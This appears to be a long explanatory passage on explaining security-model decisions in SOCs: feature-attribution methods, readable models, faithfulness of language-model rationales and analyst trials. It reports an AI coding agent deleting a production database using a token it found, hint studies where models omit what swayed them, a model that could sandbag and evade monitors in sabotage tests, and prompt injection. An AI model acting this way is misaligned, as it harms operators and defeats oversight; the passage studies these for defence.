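LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have low stability because they rely on randomly altered copies of the case. An analyst who runs one of them twice on the same alert may get two different lists of reasons. On the Android detector that reads an app's instructions, at most 4% of the top 50 features stayed the same from run to run. The other methods have perfect stability scores only because they involve no chance, and they can still return the same wrong explanation every time.

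The most serious problem for a SOC is completeness, or whether a method can explain every case. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA learn from altered copies of an input that change the model's verdict. Removing a few features often makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. On one Android data set, only 31% of the harmless apps produced enough copies with the opposite verdict (at least 5%), so the explanation could be empty or meaningless for most of the apps in that data set. The same could happen when an analyst asks why a model dismissed an alert, which is the decision a SOC most needs to check.

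Wei and colleagues later found a partial remedy: they replaced the features of harmless traffic with values from the most similar malicious traffic instead of setting them to zero. On their four detectors, this raised the share of copies that looked malicious from 3–8% to 22–28%. But the method needs a collection of known attacks and can't show how the model would react to an unfamiliar one.

An adversary can also manipulate explanations so that they no longer reflect what produced the output. Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods weak against such manipulation.

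They recommend integrated gradients or LRP when a team has the network's weights. Without the weights, they suggest LIME, or training a substitute network on the black box's outputs and explaining the substitute. (Trustee's decision trees are similar substitutes.) On average, the substitutes for one Android detector shared about seven of their ten most important features with the original. For the PDF detector, the average was between five and six. An explanation may therefore be accurate for the substitute but wrong for the product the team bought.

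The explanations were still good enough to find faults. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones, but also on details such as the number of US letter-sized pages. The vulnerability detector gave weight to semicolons and brackets. For some Android malware, by contrast, the explanations highlighted instructions in the code that intercepted text messages and phone calls. A developer can use such results even if some of the explanations are wrong, because a fault that affects the whole model appears repeatedly, but an analyst with a single alert can't look for that repetition.

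### Why the best method changes from study to study

Later studies reached different conclusions about which methods are most faithful. Bhusal and colleagues compared nine methods on system logs, PDF malware and manipulated images, and scored eight of them numerically. They changed input features and measured how well each method's attributions matched the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients had the highest correlation, at 0.777, compared with 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP.

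Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, using real alerts from the security operations center (SOC) of Tallinn University of Technology. The network misclassified 15 of 4,000 test cases. DeepLIFT's explanations scored 0.756 on a similar measure of faithfulness, compared with 0.421 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.176 for integrated gradients.

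The table ranks the methods by each study's main measure of faithfulness. Wei and colleagues compared xNIDS with five older methods on four detectors, so for their study the table uses the average across all four.

| Study | Integrated gradients | LRP or DeepLIFT | LIME | SHAP | Methods ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | 6 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | 1st | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8 |
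| Wei and colleagues | 5th | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4 |

Integrated gradients came first twice and near or at the bottom twice, so a team can't rely on a general recommendation to use them. LRP and DeepLIFT did well more consistently, and their fifth-place score was close to the third-place score (0.667 against 0.676). LIME beat SHAP in all four studies, though only narrowly in the last three. SHAP also comes in several versions. Warnecke and colleagues used one that needs only the model's outputs, while Kalakoti and colleagues used one that works with the network's internals.

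xNIDS came first in the study by Wei and colleagues, but they developed it and also tuned its settings. LEMNA came first in its developers' tests as well, and last in theirs. Until another group repeats the comparison, the result for xNIDS is best treated as provisional.

Part of the variation may come from the tests. Researchers usually remove a feature by setting it to zero or another baseline, which can create an input unlike any the model has seen. The score may then fall because the input is unusual, even if the feature was unimportant. The test may also favour a method that uses the same baseline. Bhusal and colleagues describe another test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned, and they note that some methods fail this test.

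The methods also give different explanations for individual cases. Warnecke and colleagues compared each method's ten highest-ranked features, and for the vulnerability detector every method produced a different set. When Bhusal and colleagues explained the DeepLog alert, three methods ranked the first event in the sequence, the routine receipt of a block of data, as the strongest reason for the alarm. Others scored the same event as evidence against an alarm. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave the most weight to event 10, the end of a process.

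Two methods can disagree and both be correct because they measure different things. In the payroll example, the score would fall by 0.7 if the country were familiar, while 0.45 is the amount the country adds to the score when averaged over every order in which the signs can be added. An analyst who wants to know whether the clerk's plane ticket would clear her needs the 0.7. Methods can also disagree because they use different baselines or because of chance. Two conflicting heat maps don't show which of these is the cause.

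In that situation, people tend to choose the explanation they find plausible. Bhusal and colleagues showed explanations to two experts, neither of whom could know what the models had relied on. A malware expert with more than ten years of experience reviewed the PDF results and said they would use only the methods that ranked the position of images first. A log expert was surprised that several methods ranked the first event highest and thought event 10 should have been ranked highest instead.

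The same problem affects how researchers judge the methods. Bhusal and colleagues considered occlusion's explanations of the PDF classifier poor because the explanations gave weight to creation dates and page sizes, which are weak indicators of malware. They concluded that occlusion's good numerical score was misleading. But Warnecke and colleagues had found that a similar network, trained on the same kind of PDF data, relied on accidental details, including a feature of the creation date. Occlusion may therefore have accurately shown that the classifier relied on such details too.

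Kalakoti and colleagues asked SOC analysts to name the five features that matter most for an alert, then counted how many of them each explanation method ranked in its top five. DeepLIFT included 3.4 of the five on average and integrated gradients 1.7. The researchers call this measure reliability, but it measures agreement with the analysts, and the network may have learned to use other features. They also measured the share of all attribution that fell on the analysts' features. DeepLIFT averaged 0.78, but the standard deviation was about 25, so we can conclude very little from the average. The variation is probably this large because positive and negative attributions sometimes cancel out, which leaves a divisor close to zero.

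Newer work still aims for explanations that agree with experts. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework that explains intrusion alerts in line with analysts' domain knowledge. Such explanations could be easier to use, but they could also hide the model's use of a shortcut if they replace its real reason with one an analyst expects.

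On usability, Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' coherence with expert knowledge as low for logs and images and medium for malware. They rated actionability, or whether someone could act on the explanation without further inquiry, as low for logs and images and low to medium for malware. All four experts they interviewed, one each for logs and malware and two for images, said that current methods could not provide a meaningful explanation for real tasks. With so few experts, the ratings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

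A team can check an explanation more directly by changing the feature it names and running the model again. If the explanation names the new country, the analyst can enter a familiar one and see whether the score falls. This takes one query and doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation convincing. The check is harder when features depend on one another. Changing a packet's protocol, for example, makes several other fields invalid. If the explanation method involves chance, the team can run it several times and keep only the features that recur. The team should also choose its method before an alert arrives, so that it isn't tempted to pick the explanation it likes best.

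### Using a readable model instead

The disagreements between methods strengthen Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models in high-stakes decisions, and there is also a logical argument for it. If a simple explanation matched a black box on every possible input, the team could use it instead of the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some inputs, and the analyst usually doesn't know which. With the four-row table at the start of this section, the analyst can look up what happens without the new country and needs no attribution.

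The usual objection to readable models is that they would miss too many attacks, and the PDF files give a rough idea of how many. A rule that flags every file containing JavaScript would catch 88% of the malicious files in that data set and wrongly flag 6% of the harmless ones. The neural network caught 99.8% of the malicious files in its test. A small decision tree with a few more features might close some of that gap. The network also relied on accidental details of the collection that might not hold for next year's files, so the comparison may overstate its advantage over a readable model in use.

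The reply is stronger when a model works on raw data. One of the Android detectors reads up to 520,000 instructions per app. A linear formula with a weight for each instruction would be simple in form, but nobody could read it. To get a readable formula, someone would first have to summarise the instructions as a few meaningful features, such as "sends text messages to premium numbers", and the summary might leave out the trick that a new piece of malware uses.

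A readable model is more likely to work on the Tallinn alerts, because each alert group is already a row of named attributes, and the analysts could say which five they considered most important. But one of the five, SCAS, is a label from a clustering algorithm that marks an alert group as usual or unusual. A decision tree that used SCAS would show the analyst that the label mattered, but not why the algorithm had assigned it.

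## Can a language model explain its own security decision?

The reasons a language model gives for a verdict come from the same opaque process as the verdict, and nothing in that process forces them to match what caused it. Language models may still appear to avoid the problems of other black-box models, because an analyst can ask for reasons and get an answer in plain English. A triage agent usually writes its reasons into the ticket without being asked.

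### How a verdict and a rationale come about

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The verdict "close" takes a token or two, and the rationale may take a few hundred more.

Suppose a triage model reads an alert a, writes its verdict v first and then adds a rationale r. The probability of the whole answer is

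P(v, r | a) = P(v | a) × P(r | a, v)

The first factor does not include the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. The second factor is the probability of a rationale given the verdict. If the software had picked "escalate", the model would probably have written reasons for escalating.

Developers can reverse the order. They train "reasoning models" to write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer:

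P(r, v | a) = P(r | a) × P(v | a, r)

The verdict can now depend on the reasoning, but it can still depend directly on the alert because a remains in the last factor. If the alert contains the line "severity: low" from an older tool, that line can push the verdict towards "close" even when the reasoning discusses only which programs were running on the laptop.

### An explanation written after the damage

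An account that a model writes when asked later what happened is even weaker evidence. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said it had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It then found an access token for Railway, which hosted the database, and deleted the storage volume in nine seconds.

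Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced what he called a written confession. The agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," and added that it had deleted the volume to "fix" the credentials. Crane took this as evidence that Cursor's safeguards and his own project rules had failed at the same time.

The confession may be true, but it isn't independent evidence of why the agent did what it did. Although it reads like a memory, somebody who had seen only the rules, the list of commands and Crane's question could have written much the same text, and nothing guarantees that the model drew on anything more.

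The hosting company's records were more useful. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately, whereas deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. It also recovered all the data, although Crane had at first reported that three months of bookings were gone.

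These records show how the deletion was possible but not why the agent attempted it. Abdelwahab writes that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but this is also a guess from its behaviour. An engineer could test that guess by rebuilding the environment, running the agent many times with and without the mismatched credentials, and counting how often it tries to delete something. A SOC could do the same after an agent wrongly cuts a server off from the network.

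### Planting a cause and looking for it in the rationale

To find out whether a rationale reports what caused an answer, researchers need to know the cause, so they plant one:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
3. If the model switches to B, they count the hint as the cause.
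4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an analyst can't assume that a detailed rationale is candid. When training led a model to exploit such hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

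Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, went from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

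The result also depends on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young's main method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
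|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models were most open about the professor when measured by the word search, but they left out the professor's influence nearly half the time under the stricter judge. Both results can be right, because a model can mention the professor, appear to work the problem out independently, and still arrive at the professor's answer. The same thing could be happening when an analyst reads "the previous shift considered this benign, but I checked the process tree" in a model's explanation.

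A model with a high faithfulness rate can still give many unfaithful rationales if it often follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hints it followed in 68.3% of cases, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash, but it also followed hints about twice as often (44.6% of runs against 22.4%). Each model therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14% of runs, calculated by multiplying how often it followed hints by the share of those it left unacknowledged. This figure matters to a SOC because it estimates how often something missing from the rationale changes the verdict.

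A model's final answer can also omit information that appears in its reasoning. Using a simple keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the gap may partly reflect ordinary summarising, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning. If the ticket stores only the final answer, the analyst probably won't see any mention of the hint.

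### Is an incomplete rationale unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose an alert carries the note "a senior analyst thinks this is routine". The note might lead the model to write "this looks like a maintenance script", and that sentence might then lead it to close the alert. Because the sentence helped produce the verdict, the rationale is accurate, but it is incomplete because it omits the note that prompted the idea.

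The distinction is sound, so "the model lied about its reasons" is a poor summary of these experiments. But it doesn't help the analyst much. If the senior analyst's note was wrong, she needs to know about it, and a rationale that starts one step after the note won't lead her there.

The test can also wrongly count a rationale as unfaithful. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model may switch to the suggested answer by chance when its input changes, in which case the rationale is correct not to credit the hint. This matters most for weak hints, such as the claim about an earlier conversation. That hint changed only 650 answers, so chance could account for a larger share of them, and part of the low rate at which rationales credited it may be an artefact.

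Researchers can also test a model's reasoning by altering it. They cut the text short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the verdict stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the effect varied considerably between tasks. A good result on exam questions therefore doesn't show that the same model's reasoning about alerts is faithful.

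A SOC can run the hint test on its own alerts, and it needs only the agent's inputs and outputs:

1. Take old alerts that the team has since confirmed as real attacks, and run the agent several times on each. Keep the alerts that it escalates every time.
2. Add one line that shouldn't settle the matter, such as "closed as benign last week" or a low severity score.
3. Count how many verdicts change to "close".
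4. Read the rationales for those verdicts and count how many give the added line as a reason.

Suppose the verdict changes for 60 of 400 alerts, and 33 of those 60 rationales mention the line. The faithfulness rate is 55%. In the other 27 cases, almost 7% of all alerts, the agent dismissed a real attack for a reason it didn't give. The 60 dismissals are the more urgent problem. The team can reduce them by removing old verdicts and scores from what the agent reads, which doesn't require understanding the model.

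### Using the reasoning as an alarm

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still give useful warnings. If an agent writes that it will disable a log because the log keeps raising errors, a person or another model reading along can stop it, even if the text omits some of the reasons for the decision. Monitorability is researchers' term for how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

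In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so the decline isn't limited to very short answers.

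Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but its admission that monitorability fell is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

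An attacker might tell the triage agent to hide its reasons, although no one in the SOC ordinarily would. Attackers control some of the text that the agent reads, such as file names, email subjects and the names that browsers report to a server. An instruction planted there is called a prompt injection. OpenAI says that Astra resists these much better than its predecessor did. A successful injection could still affect both the verdict and the reasoning, so a SOC shouldn't rely on the reasoning alone to reveal one.

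Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. A model built this way can do more of its work without writing any text. The experts who talked to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further, until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque.

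The SOC may not receive the model's reasoning. Some interfaces return the full text, as they did for most open models in Young's study, while others return a summary or only the final answer. OpenAI monitors full reasoning inside the company and has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. The supplier can therefore see things about the agent that its customer may not. A summary is further removed from the decision than the full text, because whatever wrote it chose what to leave out, and the customer can't compare it with the original. Before buying a triage agent, a team should find out which of these texts the product stores in its tickets and whether an investigator can get the full version later.

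### Explanations that match the attack

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examined language models' explanations of real log data, a task closer to security work than answering exam questions. Its benchmark, AuditBench, contains 51 scenarios from Linux and Windows machines, some with attacks and some without. Five language models, all from 2025, classified alerts and looked for three things attackers do after breaking in: moving to other machines ("lateral movement"), securing lasting access ("persistence") and stealing data ("exfiltration"). Each model wrote a deliberation before its verdict.

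The researchers knew what had happened in each scenario, so they could score the explanations. For each scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the known attack steps and a standard description of the technique into a paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the explanation with this paragraph and scored it from 1 to 5, adding points for correct details, such as the name of the malicious file, and deducting them for contradictions and irrelevant activity.

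| Task | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Classifying alerts | 3.79 |
| Lateral movement | 4.64 |
| Persistence | 4.42 |
| Exfiltration | 4.23 |

Two researchers checked the judge by scoring 30 explanations themselves. The judge's scores were within a point of their consensus in 93.3% of cases and slightly lower on average. The judge didn't obviously favour its own model family, since the two Gemini models got the lowest scores for classification.

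But Anand and colleagues scored only the explanations of attacks that a model had correctly detected. For lateral movement, the task with the best explanations, each of the five models had 24 instances to find in the processed logs, and together they found 35 of a possible 120. GPT-5 had a perfect explanation score but found only two of its 24. The average of 4.64 therefore covers the minority of cases in which a model had detected the attack, and these were probably the clearest ones.

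It also leaves out the false alarms. On the public part of the data, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged all five attacks in the classification task, but it also flagged 116 of the 145 harmless stretches of log, so most of the explanations an analyst read would describe attacks that never happened.

The researchers read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four of the models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One was a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran a file whose name suggested that it deleted security archives. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence". In 17 cases the reasoning also cited the order of events, such as which program had started which.

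Anand and colleagues conclude that the models appear to give too much weight to unusual names. That is reasonable, but it relies on the models' own accounts, which the hint tests call into question. An analyst could check the conclusion as she would check a feature attribution, by renaming the task "weekly_maintenance" and seeing whether the alarm disappears.

High scores have the same weakness. Suppose an older tool has labelled an alert "critical", and the agent escalates it because of that label. Its rationale describes a malicious script that is really there. This explanation would deserve 5 out of 5 when compared with the true attack, even though the script did not affect the verdict. When the older tool labels the next such script "low", the agent may close the alert, which the analyst could not have predicted from the first rationale.

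A factually correct rationale still helps the analyst investigating the first alert. She can look up the script mentioned in it and confirm the attack without caring how the model found it. She needs a faithful rationale to predict what the agent will do next time or to find out why it missed something.

### Turning attributions into prose

Feature attributions are hard to read, so some developers might ask a language model to put them into plain language. In the payroll alert, the Shapley values were 0.45 for the new country and 0.35 for the large transfer. A language model might turn these into "The clerk's account was probably compromised, since an attacker abroad logged in and then moved money."

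This explanation is easier to understand than two numbers, but most of it isn't in the attributions, which record only how much each sign added to a score. The language model added the attacker, the sequence of events and the judgement that somebody compromised the account, based on what usually happens in such stories. Such a translation could also hide a shortcut in the risk model.

Two black boxes are now between the alert and the analyst, and either could have introduced an error. The attribution method may have named the wrong features, and the language model may then have dropped one, reversed its direction or invented a connection. She can't tell from the prose which of these happened.

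Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, combine attribution and prose in a different way. Their system, AIDR, is meant to give analysts a few short reasons instead of a long chain of thought. To create its training examples, they proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes 10 to 15 reasoning steps for an alert whose correct label is known.
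2. For each step, the researchers calculate how strongly a small change in its internal representation would alter the probability of the correct label. This is a gradient, as in the methods for neural networks, but applied to sentences instead of input features.
3. They divide each step's relevance by its length and keep the highest-ranking steps, usually three to five.
4. They check that the shortened reasoning still makes the correct label almost as probable as the full version did, and add another step if it doesn't.

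Zhao and colleagues then train smaller models to write such short lists, followed by a verdict that a SOAR platform can process. They report 94.2% accuracy in grading risk and 40.6% less delay than with full reasoning, and describe the result as auditable.

The check in step 4 improves on a plain prose translation because it tests whether the selected sentences are enough to support the label. But it applies only to the training examples and the model that helped create them. When the finished system handles a live alert, it calculates no gradients. It writes three to five sentences that resemble the ones it learned from, and whether they affected the verdict is as uncertain as with any other rationale. An auditor can verify the facts in those sentences, but would need something like the hint test to determine whether they influenced the verdict.

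A team can often report ordinary attributions without a language model. A fixed template can produce "Risk score 0.9. New country: +0.45. Large transfer: +0.35. Compared with: a login with neither feature." This reads less smoothly than a model's prose, but a template can't invent details such as an attacker. If the team prefers the model's prose, it can print the numbers beside the text and use a simple program to check that every feature mentioned is in the attributions and that the text correctly says whether it raised or lowered the score.

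## Do explanations help analysts decide better?

Researchers have mostly asked analysts what they think of explanations, and rarely measured whether analysts who see one make fewer mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a 2026 paper on how to present a model's confidence, says few studies examine the effect on escalation decisions. It's also unclear what to compare a model's explanation with, because analysts make many good decisions that they can't explain.

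### How well analysts explain their own decisions

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts of a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. The six test cases had occurred in that SOC some weeks earlier and contained 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was real and wrote down why. Three reviewers then judged whether the text showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst.

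| Case | Alarm | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | false | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | false | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | false | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi link | false | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script in quarantine | real | 10 | 4 |

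The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). They explained 57 of these, and the reviewers accepted 22 of the explanations (39%), although the results by case add up to 23. One rejected explanation was that the security software had recognised the script as malicious, which is true but would fit any alert from that software. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in the SOC's database of its machines.

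These figures come from one team working under time pressure. The researchers chose the cases, and since four of the six alarms were false, an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. A footnote also calls the Windows case a true alarm, although the rest of the paper treats it as false. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly. The reviewers also compared each explanation with the cause of the alarm, not with the analyst's actual reasons. An analyst who wrote that the traffic looked regular may have reported those reasons accurately, even if the verdict was right only by luck.

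The results still give reason to doubt that analysts would catch a model's bad explanations. In the developer case, 11 analysts knew that the alarm was false, but only one could say why. If a model had given the others a plausible but wrong cause, they would have had little to check it against.

### What analysts say they want

For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence that triggered the alert (such as a known malicious domain) and the next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores or uncertainty figures. A bare percentage didn't satisfy them either, and one SOC manager wanted to know how the system had arrived at it.

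Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn which cases those were as they used the tool.

A less accurate model can be the sensible choice if it explains its alerts. An explanation such as "The sender's domain is rare and the link is on a blocklist" gives an analyst two facts to check, so she may catch errors that she would miss if a more accurate model gave her only a score. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov also argue that a SOC may sometimes be better off with a model that raises more false alarms, if analysts find its alerts easier to understand.

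An explanation can seem relevant without being faithful or correct, and analysts learn only from the errors they discover. An investigation will usually show that the model was wrong to escalate an alert, but if it wrongly dismisses one, probably nobody will find out, and the analyst will remember the dismissal as a success. Her trust can therefore grow even if the model is missing attacks.

Rastogi and colleagues also describe a "trust-explainability curve", in which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls with too much. They derived it from interview statements, so it shows how analysts talk about trust, not how often they are right to trust a model. In a pilot, an interface that adapted explanations to the analyst's role cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or whether they made better decisions.

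Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. The researchers showed them alerts about a network scan, one from a handwritten rule and one from a neural network. They first showed the neural network's alert without an explanation, then with the three features that LIME or SHAP had ranked highest. The interviewees thought that neither kind of alert was faster to analyze and that the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. Many wanted to understand the model as a whole, although the researchers had expected only developers to want this.

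One interviewee said that LIME and SHAP showed features "I never would have thought of checking". Such features could be useful, but a model's shortcuts would also surprise an analyst. The second feature on SHAP's list was the counter in each packet that drops by one at every router, which had also made nPrintML look so accurate on simulated attacks. Without further tests, the interviewees couldn't know whether the model had learned a sign of scanning or a quirk of its training data.

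In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues studied how practitioners see machine-learning security tools. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the study found that these tools often lack explanations with enough context for an analyst to act on. Analysts in different studies thus ask for similar explanations, but this doesn't show that getting them would improve their decisions.

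### Why higher accuracy can be misleading

Analysts rely too much on a model if they accept its wrong verdicts, and too little if they reject its right ones. If the only choice is between "malicious" and "harmless", and the model is right in a share a of cases, the analyst's accuracy is

accuracy = a × P(accept | model right) + (1 − a) × P(reject | model wrong)

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and an analyst accepts 80% of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The developers then add explanations that persuade her to accept 95% of the verdicts but don't help her tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, but she catches 5% of the model's errors instead of 20%.

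These explanations would look successful in an experiment that reported only overall accuracy. To find out whether explanations help people recognise errors, researchers have to include wrong verdicts and report those results separately.

### A trial with planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own phishing triage agent for the company. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft sorted emails that its employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open a file with a short rationale. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but didn't know that an agent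 was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a phishing email to "not malicious" and attached a rationale that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For instance, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one such miss and one planted false alarm.

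| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts correct without the agent | Analysts correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | not malicious | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | malicious (planted error) | 52% | 46% |
| Phishing | not malicious (planted error) | 83% | 54% |

The differences were statistically significant only for emails that the agent had labeled "not malicious". When that verdict was wrong, analysts with the agent missed the phishing email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without it. They weren't significantly more likely to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict, perhaps because the word prompts people to look closely.

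The same reliance helped them with harmless emails. Suppose the agent has called 1,000 emails "not malicious" and 50 of them are phishing, the same proportion as in the trial. At the rates in the table, analysts working alone would miss about 9 phishing emails and wrongly flag about 333 harmless ones. With the agent, they would miss 23 and wrongly flag 133. They would avoid about 200 false alarms but let through 14 or 15 more attacks, so the agent would be worth using on these emails unless a missed attack did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. The trial's scoring penalized a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. In a real company, where one stolen password can lead to a serious breach, a missed attack could easily do more than 14 times as much harm.

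Bono recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent labels harmless, since they mostly agree with it. If the agent stayed as accurate as it was on the original emails, analysts would then find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as without it, and 83% of this gain comes from having fewer emails to review. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the phishing emails deliberately mislabeled as harmless, and they would miss all of these if they stopped reviewing emails with that label.

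The trial doesn't show how much the rationales contributed to any of this. The same analysts received the verdict, the rationale and the accuracy figures, and some may never have opened the file with the rationale. To isolate the rationale's effect, the trial would have needed a group that received only the verdict and the accuracy figures.

### Comparing forms of explanation

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, sometimes included sliders that participants could move to see how the recommendation would change.

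| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants worked fastest with the written rationale, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Participants decided more accurately with counterfactuals, which took 4.5 seconds longer and felt like more work. The difference between counterfactuals and the combined form was not statistically significant.

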